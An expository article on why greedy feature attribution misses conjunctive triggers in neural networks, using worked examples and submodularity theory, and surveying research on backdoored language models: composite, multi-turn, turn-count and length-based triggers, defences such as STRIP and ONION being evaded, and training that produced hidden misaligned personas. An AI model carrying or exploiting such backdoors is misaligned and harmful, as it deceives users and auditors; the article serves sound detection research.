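# When greedy attribution misses conjunctive triggers in neural networks

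## How greedy explanations work and what a conjunctive trigger is

Feature attribution explains a neural network's output by identifying the parts of the input that the output depends on. These parts, called features, may be words in a prompt, patches of an image or documents a chatbot retrieved before answering. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) lists three uses for feature attribution with language models: crediting sources, finding context that can be cut, and catching some attacks in which an outsider plants text for the model to read.

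Greedy attribution builds an explanation one feature at a time, each time adding the feature that raises a score most. Like other greedy algorithms, it doesn't revise earlier choices. This works well when every important feature noticeably raises the score by itself. It can miss a conjunctive trigger, which is a set of features that sets off a behaviour only when all of them are present. For example, a tampered model might misbehave only if three particular words appear in the same prompt. Any one of those words may barely change the score by itself, in which case testing features one at a time gives little evidence for selecting any of them.

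### Masking and the value function

To learn what a feature contributes, one runs the network without it. Most networks cannot accept an input with a hole in it, so something has to fill the gap, and this filling-in is masking. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, give the example of the sentence "The sequel truly elevated the original". Keeping the first two and last two words means feeding the model "The sequel", then two neutral placeholder tokens, then "the original". (A token is the unit in which a language model reads text, usually a word or a piece of one.)

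*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 existing explanation methods all work by removing features, but differ in how they remove them, what model behaviour they measure and how they summarise the measurements. Some fill in zeros or grey pixels, some blur the region, and some average over values drawn from other data. A feature's measured effect is always relative to the filler used. If the filler is black, for example, masking a black pixel changes nothing. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) points out that explanations built this way often leave out dark objects, such as a dark-coloured dog.

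With the filler fixed, the value function f(S) is the behaviour's score when we keep only the features in the set S and mask the rest. An input of n features has 2ⁿ such sets, or 1,048,576 for 20 tokens. The choice of score depends on the task. For classification, Butler and colleagues use the logit of the predicted class, which is the raw number a network computes before turning its outputs into probabilities. For generated text, they use perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts its own original answer once parts of the prompt are gone. Liaw and colleagues suggest the log-probability of the original answer. None of these is a probability, so f need not lie between 0 and 1.

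### Adding and removing one feature at a time

The marginal gain of a feature i at a set S is the change in f when i joins S:

f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)

The gain depends on S as well as on i, so the same word can have a large gain when added to one set and none when added to another.

Forward greedy selection starts with every feature masked. At each step, it computes the marginal gain of unmasking each remaining feature and unmasks the one with the largest gain, stopping after k features. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) describes the ideal ordering that this procedure approximates, which is the one with the highest total when the scores of its first feature, its first two, its first three and so on are added up. Finding that ordering exactly would mean searching over all permutations, so in practice people use the greedy approximation, which still takes many runs of the network. Gu, Zhang and colleagues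 (2026), in *PhaseWin*, where the features are regions of an image, note that each step rescores every remaining candidate, so the number of runs grows with the square of the number of features. A complete ordering of 20 features takes 210 runs, and one of 1,000 features takes about half a million.

Backward elimination starts from the full input and removes features one at a time, as long as the behaviour persists. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, apply it to single inputs. At each step they mask the remaining feature whose removal lowers the score least, and they use a threshold on f to determine whether the model would still make the same decision.

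The leave-one-out score is simpler than either: it is the drop in f when one removes a single feature from the full input. *AttriBoT* (2024) defines it for the passages in a language model's context as the drop in the log-likelihood of the model's response, which requires one run for the whole context and one more for each passage. Liaw and colleagues proved that the number of runs need not grow with the length of the prompt if the score changes smoothly enough under partial masking and a small error is acceptable.

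All three procedures change one feature at a time, but they differ in which other features are present when they test it. The first step of forward greedy selection adds each feature to an empty input, while the leave-one-out score removes each feature from the complete input. Covert and colleagues observe that a method that uses only one of these measurements neglects complex interactions, because it gives all its weight to one of the feature's many marginal gains.

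After its first step, forward greedy selection measures each candidate's gain with the earlier picks already in place. Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues (2023), in *Greedy PIG*, count this as its great strength. Suppose a prompt states the same fact twice. A method that scores all features once and takes the top few may select only copies of that fact. Greedy selection takes one copy, after which the other adds nothing, so it picks a different feature next. Hsieh and colleagues say that the main downside of greedy selection is that it ignores interactions, since two features that look irrelevant apart may matter together. The two claims are compatible because they concern different pairs of features. Greedy selection accounts for interactions between a candidate and the features already picked, but not for interactions between two candidates that are both still unpicked, which produce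 the whole effect in a conjunctive trigger.

### The pure conjunction

The features that make up a conjunctive trigger are its keys. Write T for the set of all of them. In the cleanest case the value function is

f(S) = 1 if S contains every key in T, and f(S) = 0 otherwise.

Game theorists call this function the unanimity game, in which a coalition of players wins only if it includes every member of a certain group. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) uses the known fact that every value function is a weighted sum of these games. This means that a network's behaviour on an input, however complicated, can be written as a weighted sum of conjunctions, some of which involve a single feature and some many.

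In the pure conjunction, a key's marginal gain is 1 if all the other keys are already in S, and 0 otherwise. This is close to the worst case for forward greedy selection. Suppose three of 20 tokens are keys. All 20 gains are zero at the first step, so the procedure has to break a tie. If it breaks ties at random, the chance that its first two picks are both keys is 3/20 × 2/19, or about 1.6 per cent. The third key has a gain of 1 only in those runs. With a budget of three features, the other 98.4 per cent of runs end with a score of zero, and every gain measured along the way is also zero, so the procedure gets no evidence that a trigger exists.

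### A prompt of 20 tokens

Trained networks are seldom so tidy. A key may raise the score slightly while other keys are missing, which is its leak. Tokens that have nothing to do with the trigger may also raise the score a little by themselves, and these are decoys. A small invented example has both, and it will serve for the rest of the discussion. The prompt has 20 tokens: three keys (the set T), three decoys (the set D) and 14 inert tokens that have no effect at all. The score is

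f(S) = 0.05 × (keys in S) + 0.85 if all keys are in S + 0.08 × (decoys in S)

In unanimity-game terms, this is a sum of seven conjunctions. Six involve one token each, and the seventh, which has by far the largest weight, involves all three keys.

| Tokens kept | f |
|---|---|
| none | 0.00 |
| one key | 0.05 |
| two keys | 0.10 |
| one decoy | 0.08 |
| three decoys | 0.24 |
| two keys and one decoy | 0.18 |
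| three keys | 1.00 |
| the whole prompt | 1.24 |

As the last row shows, f is a score, not a probability. You can think of it as a logit, shifted and rescaled so that the empty prompt scores 0 and the bare trigger scores 1.

With a budget of three, forward greedy selection first takes a decoy, because each decoy has a gain of 0.08, each key 0.05 and each inert token 0. The gains of the remaining tokens don't change, so it takes the other two decoys at the second and third steps. After 57 trial runs, it has selected no keys and reached a score of 0.24, while the three keys together would have scored 1.00. Axiotis and colleagues measure the quality of an attribution at a given budget by dividing its score by the best score possible for a set of the same size, which gives 0.24 here.

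The procedure ran correctly and made the best choice at every step according to the only measurement it makes. Making the trigger stronger would not help. Replacing 0.85 with 85 gives exactly the same run, because none of the 57 trials contains more than one key. Testing pairs would not help either, because the best of the 190 possible pairs is two decoys, which score 0.16, while two keys score 0.10. Finding the trigger requires testing the three keys together, and they are one of 1,140 possible triples of the 20 tokens. Exhaustive search is feasible for a short prompt and a trigger of known size, but infeasible for a long prompt and a larger trigger.

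The result depends on the gap of 0.03 between a decoy's gain and a key's leak. If those two values were swapped, the same procedure would take the three keys in its first three steps. Whether greedy selection finds a conjunctive trigger therefore depends heavily on how much its parts add before all of them are present, which is a property of the network that has to be measured by experiment. The mathematical guarantees for greedy selection assume diminishing returns, or at least returns that do not grow too steeply, but in this example the first key adds 0.05 and the last adds 0.90.

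### What it means to detect the trigger

People who ask whether a method "detects" a conjunctive trigger may mean any of three questions, and a method can do well on one and be useless for another.

One test is whether the method finds the keys in a triggered input, meaning an input that contains the whole trigger and shows the behaviour. This is the situation of someone who has seen the model misbehave on a particular prompt and wants to know which tokens caused it. The forward greedy run above fails this test, even though the task is comparatively easy, since the full prompt is available to experiment on and f starts high. Carter and colleagues built their method for this situation and apply it only to inputs whose score already passes the threshold.

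Another question is whether the method shows that the keys act only jointly. A list of the right tokens does not show this. Suppose that each key in the 20-token prompt added one third to the score on its own, with no joint effect. The three keys together would still score 1.00, and a method that returned the most important tokens would give the same list as for the conjunctive model. But one key alone scores 0.33 in the additive model and 0.05 in the conjunctive one. Someone who wants to disarm the trigger by deleting a single token needs to know which model they have.

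*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a language model judges whether a film review is favourable. The review contains the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", and masking "never" turns the model's score from positive to negative. Methods that give each word its own score credit both "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment. These scores are correct but incomplete, and they would mislead a reader who took them to mean that "fails" is positive on its own. The positive sentiment comes from the two words together, which single-word scores cannot represent.

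Finding the trigger is hardest without a triggered input, as when an auditor suspects that a model hides some behaviour but has never seen it. The definitions so far don't help in this case, because the value function scores subsets of a given input, and if the input lacks even one key, so does every subset. An auditor could evaluate all 1,048,576 maskings of a 20-token prompt that contains two of the three keys and never set off the behaviour. At best, the results would show the leaks of those two keys, which would look no different from decoys. The auditor therefore has to search over the prompts that somebody might write, instead of the subsets of one prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 21 trillion possible sets of three, even ignoring their order and the surrounding text. The auditor may not even know which output to score, since choosing f requires some idea of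 what the hidden behaviour is.

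## Kinds of conjunctive trigger and how much their parts reveal

Most conjunctive triggers that researchers have measured in language models belong to backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in a model through training and that appears only when the input meets a secret condition. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sorts backdoors into single-trigger, multi-trigger and "triggerless" ones, which respond to a topic or style and not to a particular string. These categories mix what kind of thing a key is with how the keys combine. For example, a backdoor that needs two topics to come up in the same conversation has two keys, but *Lethe* lists it as triggerless. Attribution depends heavily on how the keys combine, because that determines which maskings of an input change the score.

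### Five ways for keys to combine

Suppose a model misbehaves on prompts that contain certain code words, or keys. The table gives five rules it might follow. They use the invented keys "amber", "falcon" and "quartz" (A, F and Q) and a blocker, "test" (B), which prevents the behaviour. The last column writes each rule as a weighted sum of conjunctions. For example, AF is 1 when "amber" and "falcon" are both present and 0 otherwise.

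| Rule | The model misbehaves when | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| All keys required | "amber" and "falcon" both appear | AF |
| Keys in a set order | "amber" appears before "falcon" | none, since word order matters |
| At least two of three keys | any two of "amber", "falcon" and "quartz" appear | AF + AQ + FQ − 2AFQ |
| Exactly one of two keys | "amber" or "falcon" appears, but not both | A + F − 2AF |
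| Keys present, blocker absent | "amber" and "falcon" appear and "test" does not | AF − AFB |

Only the all-keys rule is a pure conjunction, but several of the others look like it, or like something simpler, when one masks a single prompt. The ordered rule, for example, gets the same scores as the all-keys rule. Masking hides words without rearranging them, so if "amber" comes before "falcon" in the triggered input, it comes first in every masked version that keeps both. One has to swap the words to find out that their order matters.

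Single-feature tests fail on the two-of-three rule whether they start from the full prompt or an empty one. If all three keys are in the prompt, removing any one leaves two, so the behaviour persists and every leave-one-out score is zero. Adding any one key to an empty prompt doesn't trigger the behaviour either. Backward elimination works better, since it drops one key without losing the behaviour and then has to keep the other two. However, it finds only one of the three pairs that work. Someone who relied on that result and filtered out "amber" would still be exposed to the pair "falcon" and "quartz".

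Under the exactly-one rule, a prompt that contains "amber" but not "falcon" appears to have an ordinary one-word trigger. Nothing in the prompt suggests that adding "falcon" would cancel the effect.

### Why masking cannot reveal an absent blocker

Suppose a prompt contains "amber" and "falcon" but not "test", and the model misbehaves on it. Let N be the set of the prompt's features. Under the all-keys rule, f(S) = 1 whenever S contains both keys. The blocked rule also requires that S not contain "test". Masking can only produce subsets of N, and "test" isn't in N, so this extra condition always holds. The two rules differ only by the term −AFB, which is zero on every subset of N because none contains "test".

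The two rules therefore give the same result on every masking of the prompt. No method that works only from these scores, greedy or otherwise, can tell the rules apart, however many runs it makes.

The explanation is correct for the prompt it explains, but it can mislead people about other prompts. An investigator who puts the same two keys into a new prompt that happens to contain "test" will see normal behaviour, and may wrongly conclude that the keys were misidentified. To find the blocker, the investigator has to insert text into a triggered input and check whether the behaviour stops, and the blocker could be anything that somebody might write. The blocker would be easy to find in a prompt that also contains both keys, because removing it turns the behaviour on, which gives it a leave-one-out score of −1. But the model behaves normally on that prompt, so nobody has a reason to examine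 it.

Input length can also act as a blocker. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) describes backdoors that respond to the number of tokens in the input, including some that fire only when the length is between two limits. Any text that takes the input past the upper limit switches the behaviour off. Wen and colleagues point out that this can defeat STRIP, a defence that mixes other text into an input and checks whether the output stays suspiciously stable. In their tests, STRIP added about 60 tokens per input, which could push the length past the upper limit of a narrow range.

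### Keys in different parts of a prompt

Many prompts consist of an instruction and a text to apply it to. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) studied triggers with one key in each part. In one test, the task is to name the emotion in a short message. The keys are "instantly" in the instruction and "frankly" in the message, and the planted behaviour is to answer "joy" regardless of the message's content.

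Huang and colleagues also measured how often the model wrongly answers "joy" when only part of the trigger is present. This partial-trigger activation rate is a practical measure of the leak, but it needs a baseline because an untampered model also sometimes mistakes other emotions for joy. One backdoored LLaMA-7B model gave the planted answer on 99.93 per cent of prompts containing both keys, "instantly" and "frankly". It did so on 1.42 per cent of prompts with only "instantly" and 1.66 per cent of those with only "frankly". The untampered model made the same error more often, on 2.29 and 2.41 per cent of these prompts respectively, so there is no sign of a leak.

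Training on partial triggers with normal outputs keeps the leak low. In a version without such training, "frankly" alone set off the behaviour 99.96 per cent of the time and "instantly" alone 1.86 per cent. That model had learned a one-word trigger rather than a conjunction, and forward greedy selection should find that word at its first step. The attacker's intent is therefore poor evidence of what the network responds to, and one has to test the parts separately.

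The same experiments show that a network can learn only loosely where the keys belong. When the training data included single keys with normal outputs but no misplaced pairs, the behaviour appeared on 44.25 per cent of prompts with both keys in the instruction and 22.62 per cent of those with both in the message. Adding misplaced pairs to the training data reduced these rates to 1.42 and 1.74 per cent.

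When a model has only partly learned a conjunctive trigger, one key alone can often set it off. In one LLaMA-30B model, both keys together worked 50.77 per cent of the time, "frankly" alone 39.38 per cent and "instantly" alone 0.55 per cent.

Partial-trigger rates are easy to confuse with false-alarm rates on ordinary text. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports that a backdoor with a one-word trigger fired on 0.8 to 1.2 per cent of general-purpose queries, depending on the model, compared with 0.1 per cent for a five-word trigger. Longer triggers therefore seldom go off by accident, but these rates don't measure how often the backdoor fires when four of the five words are present, which is what matters for how much a trigger's parts reveal.

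### Keys spread over a conversation

A chatbot reads the earlier turns of a conversation as well as the latest message, so the keys can be in different turns. Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, placed one key in each of two user turns. The planted behaviour was a refusal to help. They compared three kinds of key: rare tokens, the names of speakers, and strings found by optimisation. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the model refused, for one set of their models. The last column is 100 minus the accuracy they report on conversations without keys.

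| Model and kind of key | Both keys | First key only | Second key only | No keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, rare tokens | 99.05 | 3.03 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B, names | 97.58 | 10.99 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| Mistral-7B, optimised strings | 93.94 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3-8B, rare tokens | 74.98 | 38.32 | 37.75 | 35.53 |
| Llama-3-8B, names | 62.86 | 11.85 | 36.62 | 8.39 |
| Llama-3-8B, optimised strings | 64.76 | 44.03 | 3.64 | 0.04 |

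In Llama-3 with rare tokens, each key leaks little on its own. The model refuses in about 38 per cent of conversations that contain one key, but it also refuses in 35.53 per cent of those with no key, so the keys add only 2.8 and 2.2 percentage points. Optimised strings leak much more, with the first key alone accounting for 44 of the 65 points that the two keys produce together.

These differences matter for greedy selection. In the Llama-3 model with optimised strings, the first key stands out on its own, and adding the other then contributes about 21 points. In the Mistral model with rare tokens, the better key adds 3 points out of 99, roughly in proportion to the leak of 0.05 in the 20-token prompt. These rates are only for keys, so they can't be used to tell whether a decoy would add more.

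Tong and colleagues borrow their design from secret sharing, an at-least-m-of-k rule from cryptography that splits a message into k pieces so that any m of them recover it and m − 1 reveal nothing. Their experiments used two keys and required both, but some of their Mistral models learned something closer to counting, so that a repeated key could stand in for the missing one. In one model with rare tokens as keys, a single copy of the first key set off the refusal 0.95 per cent of the time, while two copies, one in each turn, did so 73.77 per cent of the time. With names as keys, this happened at most 0.26 per cent of the time.

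Swapping the keys between the two turns still set off the behaviour in 69.78 to 99.57 per cent of cases across the Mistral models. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that moving a trigger within the prompt made little difference to two backdoored models, and that words other than those used in training also elicited harmful answers. An attribution method may therefore correctly identify the keys in one prompt without finding all the words that would work.

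A key can also be a whole topic. Hao, Yang and Lin (2024), in *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models*, built models that answer a harmful question only if two topics, such as robbery and drugs, have both come up in the conversation. Their Vicuna-7B model showed the planted behaviour in 94 per cent of such conversations. When only one topic had come up, it gave a safe response 96 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the untampered model's 94 per cent. Masking single words is a poor way to study such a trigger, because a question about robbery is usually still about robbery without one of its words, so it makes more sense to mask whole turns.

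Some keys are not in the user's text. In *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, Lu, He and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor with one such key on four models. It requires the conversation to have reached its ninth turn and the user's message to contain the token "cf". They write the condition as a product of two terms, each equal to 1 if its part holds and 0 if not, which is the all-keys rule. The planted response appeared 95.64 to 98.71 per cent of the time when both parts held, and the models avoided it at least 99.98 per cent of the time otherwise. Masking words in the latest message would identify "cf" but miss the turn count, which the model infers from the role labels and separators that the chat software adds. In a related backdoor that depended on the turn alone, rewriting this formatting cut the activation rate to 4.6 per cent.

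Lu and colleagues also note that a model can give the planted response a high probability while still producing its normal answer. Activation rates miss this because they count only changes in the output. A value function based on logits or log-probabilities could detect it, so a key that never triggers the behaviour by itself might still have a marginal gain that greedy selection can use.

### A token combined with a length condition

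Besides triggers based on length alone, Wen and colleagues tested one that requires the input to start with "cf" and reach a minimum length. The length condition is an at-least-m-of-k rule in which every token counts toward m. Suppose the minimum is 90 tokens, the prompt has 100, and masking deletes tokens. The behaviour persists after any ten tokens other than "cf" are deleted, but stops when an eleventh is. Each ordinary token therefore has a leave-one-out score of zero in this prompt, though in a 90-token prompt it would score as high as "cf".

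When tokens are replaced instead of deleted, the choice of filler can determine whether an explanation includes the length condition. If the model processes the placeholders like other tokens, the prompt stays long enough throughout and, unlike with deletion, "cf" looks like the whole trigger. Padding that the model ignores does not count towards the length. In a test of a model with a length-only trigger, 50-token inputs produced the target answer 26.7 per cent of the time, with or without 50 ignored padding tokens, compared with 100 per cent for real 100-token inputs. The 26.7 per cent includes cases where the target answer happened to be right.

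Deletion can also seem to remove a key when the trigger has none. Wen and colleagues applied ONION, a defence that deletes words that are improbable under a language model, to inputs with a length-only trigger. At its most aggressive setting, ONION shortened the inputs from 100 tokens to 89.9 on average, and the activation rate fell from 100 to 90.5 per cent. The rate fell because some inputs had become too short, not because ONION had found a suspicious word.

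In practice the length condition takes effect gradually. One model was meant to reveal its hidden instructions at 64 tokens or more, but it did so 15 per cent of the time at 60 tokens, 55 per cent at 63, 75 per cent at 65 and 100 per cent at 67. Inputs slightly below the threshold thus trigger the behaviour much more often than inputs far below it. A single partial-trigger rate doesn't show this difference, since it depends on which lengths the researchers tested.

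In the combined trigger, the token had more effect on its own than length did. In the first version, "cf" partly set off the behaviour in inputs that were too short. Wen and colleagues attribute this to a distinctive token being easier to learn than a gradual quantity like length. More training on inputs that nearly matched the trigger, paired with normal outputs, brought the rate of the behaviour on short inputs close to that of an untampered model.

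### Conjunctions that nobody planted

Ordinary language contains many conjunctions, such as "never fails" in the film review discussed earlier, and networks learn them without an attacker. The rating "2 out of 10" is another example. The 2 reveals little by itself because it could also come from "2 out of 2", a perfect score, and the 10 could come from "10 out of 10". A model has to combine the two numbers to interpret the rating correctly.

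Training can also create unintended triggers for harmful behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested ways to stop models from misbehaving broadly after training on a narrow set of bad examples. To test mixing in harmless data, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 per cent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned (harmful or hostile) answers to three ordinary questions, but gave them 1.4 to 8.7 per cent of the time on sea-themed versions of the same questions. For example, it sometimes gave a misaligned answer to a user bored on a fishing trip, but never to one bored on a road trip.

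Format can have a larger effect than topic. Another GPT-4o model, trained on a mix of ordinary chat and 20 per cent insecure code, gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time when the prompt asked for the answer inside a code template, and less than 0.4 per cent without it. These comparisons vary only one condition, so they show that the behaviour depends on context but not that it needs two conditions at once.

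Another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues did produce a two-key trigger. It used training data that makes GPT-4.1 take on the persona of Hitler when the prompt includes a distinctive format instruction. With that instruction, models trained in the usual way said their name was Hitler 31 per cent of the time. To suppress the persona, the researchers trained ten other models with the system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With the format instruction alone, four of these models never claimed to be Hitler, and three did so in at most 1 per cent of answers. With both the format instruction and the system prompt, the rate was close to 100 per cent, excluding one model in which suppression had failed from the start. The researchers saw nothing unusual without the format instruction. Training meant to remove a one-key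 trigger had therefore created a stronger two-key trigger, which a test of the original key alone would mostly miss.

The system prompt did not have to match exactly. "When roleplaying, be funny!" also worked in some of the models, up to 90 per cent of the time, and had no effect in others. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought the persona back at substantial rates. If a prompt that shares only a few words with the original can trigger the persona, the original may well still work with one word masked. The leave-one-out scores of its words could then all be small even though the behaviour depends on the prompt as a whole.

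## The submodularity ratio and what greedy selection guarantees

As the 20-token prompt showed, forward greedy selection can end up with a much worse set than the best one of the same size. For some value functions, mathematicians have proved a limit on how much worse. The best-known limit is for functions with diminishing returns, which they call submodular. A function f is submodular if, for every set A, every larger set B that contains A and every feature i outside B,

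f(A ∪ {i}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {i}) − f(B)

In other words, a feature's marginal gain never grows as more features are added. The earlier prompt that states one fact twice behaves this way. If the inequality is always reversed, f is supermodular. The pure conjunction is supermodular because adding a key doesn't raise the score until all the others are present. A score that adds a fixed amount for each feature is both submodular and supermodular.

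### The classical guarantee

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that, for submodular functions, forward greedy selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best score possible for a set of the same size. Bian, Buhmann and colleagues (2017) state the other conditions in *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications*. The function must be monotone, meaning that adding a feature never lowers the score, and the set can contain any features as long as there are at most k of them. They also assume that the empty set scores 0, which can be ensured by subtracting the score of the fully masked input.

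Monotonicity doesn't hold for every behaviour a neural network can have. Under the exactly-one rule and the blocked rule discussed earlier, adding a feature can switch the behaviour off, so the guarantees below cover neither rule. Submodularity has to be tested for each network and score, including the scores used to explain image classifiers.

*Submodularity in Statistics* (Johnson, Stine and Foster, 2016) explains why submodularity helps greedy selection in linear regression. Here the features are candidate predictors of an outcome, and f(S) is R², the share of the outcome's variance that the variables in S explain. If f is submodular, adding a group of variables can't raise R² by more than the sum of the increases from adding each variable separately. Any group that improves the prediction must therefore contain at least one variable that improves it alone, so the useful information can't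 depend entirely on combining variables.

Without submodularity, variables that look worthless separately can be valuable together. Johnson and colleagues give a textbook example with four data points, in which the outcome is exactly the first variable minus the second. Both variables swing between about −1,000 and 1,000, while the outcome stays between −2 and 2. Their separate correlations with the outcome are 0 and −0.0016, because the large swings cancel only when the second variable is subtracted from the first. A third variable has a correlation of 0.4472, so forward selection takes it first, and the other two still look worthless afterwards. If only two variables can be selected, greedy selection explains about 20 per cent of the variance, while the right pair explains all of it.

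The same construction works with any number of variables. Johnson and colleagues give each variable a piece of the signal plus heavy noise, chosen so that the noise cancels only when all the variables are added together. R² is then near 0 for every incomplete set and 1 for the full set, so this is a statistical version of the pure conjunction.

### The submodularity ratio

Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, introduced the submodularity ratio to measure how far a function is from having diminishing returns. Take a base set L and a group S of other features. Add up the gains that the members of S would have if each joined L alone, and divide by their gain when they all join L together:

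r(L, S) = Σ [f(L ∪ {i}) − f(L)] / [f(L ∪ S) − f(L)], where the sum runs over every i in S

Khanna, Elenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Scalable Greedy Feature Selection via Weak Submodularity*, write the ratio in this form for a single pair of sets. The submodularity ratio γ is the smallest value of r over all groups S of at most k features and all base sets L within a chosen set. For the guarantee, the chosen set is the final greedy selection, so L can be any subset of it, including the empty set.

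A function is submodular exactly when r is at least 1 for every pair of sets. If γ is 0.5, adding some group of elements together increases the function by twice the sum of the increases from adding each element separately.

We can see what γ guarantees from a single step of forward greedy selection. Let OPT be the best score of any k features, G the set selected so far, and R the features of an optimal set that are not yet in G.

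1. Adding all of R to G gives a set that contains the optimal set. Since f is monotone, this larger set scores at least OPT, so the joint gain of R is at least OPT − f(G).
2. By the definition of γ, the separate gains of the features in R add up to at least γ times their joint gain.
3. R has at most k features, so at least one of them has a gain of at least (γ/k) × (OPT − f(G)).
4. Greedy selection takes the feature with the largest gain, so its next gain is at least that large.

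Each step therefore closes at least a fraction γ/k of the gap between the current score and OPT. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − γ/k)^k × OPT, which is at most e^(−γ) × OPT. Greedy selection reaches at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best possible score. Setting γ = 1 gives the classical guarantee of 1 − 1/e.

Khanna and colleagues proved that greedy selection keeps most of its guarantee when it tests only a random sample of (n/k) × ln(1/δ) features at each step. Its expected score is then at least 1 − e^(−γ) − δ times the optimum. With n = 1,000 features, a budget of k = 10 and δ = 0.05, it needs 300 tests per step instead of about 1,000.

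### How well the ratio predicts greedy's performance

Das and Kempe tested forward selection on regression problems small enough to find the best set of variables by exhaustive search. They used house prices in Boston (15 variables), life expectancy in 65 countries (29 variables) and artificial data with 29 correlated variables, and tried budgets of two to eight variables. Forward selection found the best set or came close on all three data sets.

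Earlier theory could not explain this success. Its guarantees depended on the eigenvalues of the variables' covariance matrix, the smallest of which is close to zero when some variables nearly duplicate others. Both real data sets had such near-duplicates, so the guarantees were very weak. On average, the submodularity ratio was almost five times the smallest eigenvalue. It was above 0.2 on the real data and close to 1 on the artificial data.

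Even so, γ was below 0.4 in most cases, which guarantees only about 33 per cent of the best score. One reason for the gap is that γ depends on the worst group of features, however little that group contributes. The proof needs the ratio only for R, the optimal features not yet selected. If adding R would raise the current score by at most 20 per cent, greedy selection already has at least 1/1.2, or 83 per cent, of the best score, whatever the ratio for R. When Das and Kempe left out groups with such small gains, their estimates of γ rose to between 0.8 and 1.74.

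The experiments show that γ gives much better guarantees than eigenvalues do. Greedy selection didn't fail on any of the three data sets, so the experiments can't test whether a low γ is a useful warning of failure. Leaving out minor groups doesn't help with a conjunctive trigger, because the group with the low ratio is the trigger itself, which accounts for most of the score.

### The ratio for a conjunctive trigger

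For a pure conjunction of two or more keys, take L to be empty and S to be the set T of all the keys. Adding any one key alone gains 0 and adding them all gains 1, so r = 0/1 = 0. A monotone function has no negative gains, so γ cannot be lower than 0, and γ = 0. The guaranteed share is then 1 − e^0 = 0, so the theorem gives no guarantee for any budget large enough to hold the trigger.

The 20-token prompt has a small leak, so its γ is above zero. With a budget of three, greedy selection picks the three decoys, so each base set L is a subset of those decoys. The worst group is again T, whose members add 0.05 each alone and 1.00 together. This gives γ = 0.15/1.00 = 0.15, whichever decoys are in L. Greedy selection is therefore guaranteed at least 1 − e^(−0.15), or about 0.14, of the optimum, and it reaches 0.24.

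The value of γ depends on which base sets L are allowed. If L could be any subset of the prompt, it could contain one key. Adding either of the other two keys alone would then gain 0.05, and adding both would gain 0.95, which would lower γ to 0.105.

Bian and colleagues sharpened the guarantee by adding the curvature α, which measures how much a feature's gain can shrink as other features are added. It is 0 if no gain shrinks and 1 if some gain can shrink to nothing. The guaranteed share becomes (1/α)(1 − e^(−αγ)), which equals 1 − e^(−γ) at α = 1 and approaches γ as α approaches 0. In the 20-token prompt no gain shrinks, so α = 0 and the guarantee rises only from 0.14 to 0.15. No better guarantee is possible using these two numbers alone, because Bian and colleagues constructed functions on which greedy selection achieves exactly the guaranteed share.

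These guarantees poorly predict whether greedy selection finds a trigger. As noted earlier, it finds all three keys if the two small values are swapped, so that each key adds 0.08 alone and each decoy adds 0.05. Its base sets are then subsets of the keys. The ratio is lowest when L contains one key, because the other two add 0.16 in total separately and 1.01 together, so γ ≈ 0.16, almost the same as before. The outcome depends on whether the decoys outrank the keys, which γ doesn't measure.

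Greedy selection can still find the best set when the submodularity ratio γ is 0 and the guarantee is empty. Suppose three tokens each add 1 to the score, and two others add 0.01 together but nothing separately. The pair makes γ = 0, but with a budget of three, greedy selection picks the three strong tokens, which are the best possible set.

*Greed is Still Good* (Bai and Bilmes, 2018) shows that computing γ for a long prompt generally takes an infeasible number of evaluations of f. For the 20-token prompt, one could try every pair of sets, but the case where L is empty and k = 3 alone requires scoring all 1,140 triples. One of those triples is the trigger, so this search would find it before γ had been computed.

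### What a larger budget changes

With a budget of six instead of three, greedy selection finds all the keys in the 20-token prompt. The run takes 105 trials.

| Step | Token added | Gain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | decoy | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | decoy | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 3 | decoy | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 4 | key | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| 5 | key | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| 6 | key | 0.90 | 1.24 |

Once greedy selection has picked all the decoys, the keys have the largest remaining gains, because their leak of 0.05 exceeds the inert tokens' gain of 0. In general, the budget has to be large enough to include the keys and every token that adds more than the leak. That may be practical for a short prompt, but a long one could contain dozens of such tokens.

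The third key's gain rose from 0.05 at step 5 to 0.90 at step 6, the last step. Gains can't rise under diminishing returns, so this token must act jointly with something already selected. The run doesn't show which of the five earlier picks it acts with.

The procedure gets this far only if it continues through two steps with smaller gains than any before. A rule that stopped when the best gain fell below 0.06 would return only the three decoys. Johnson and colleagues note that, on their four data points, forward selection likewise finds the right pair only if it keeps adding variables that look useless.

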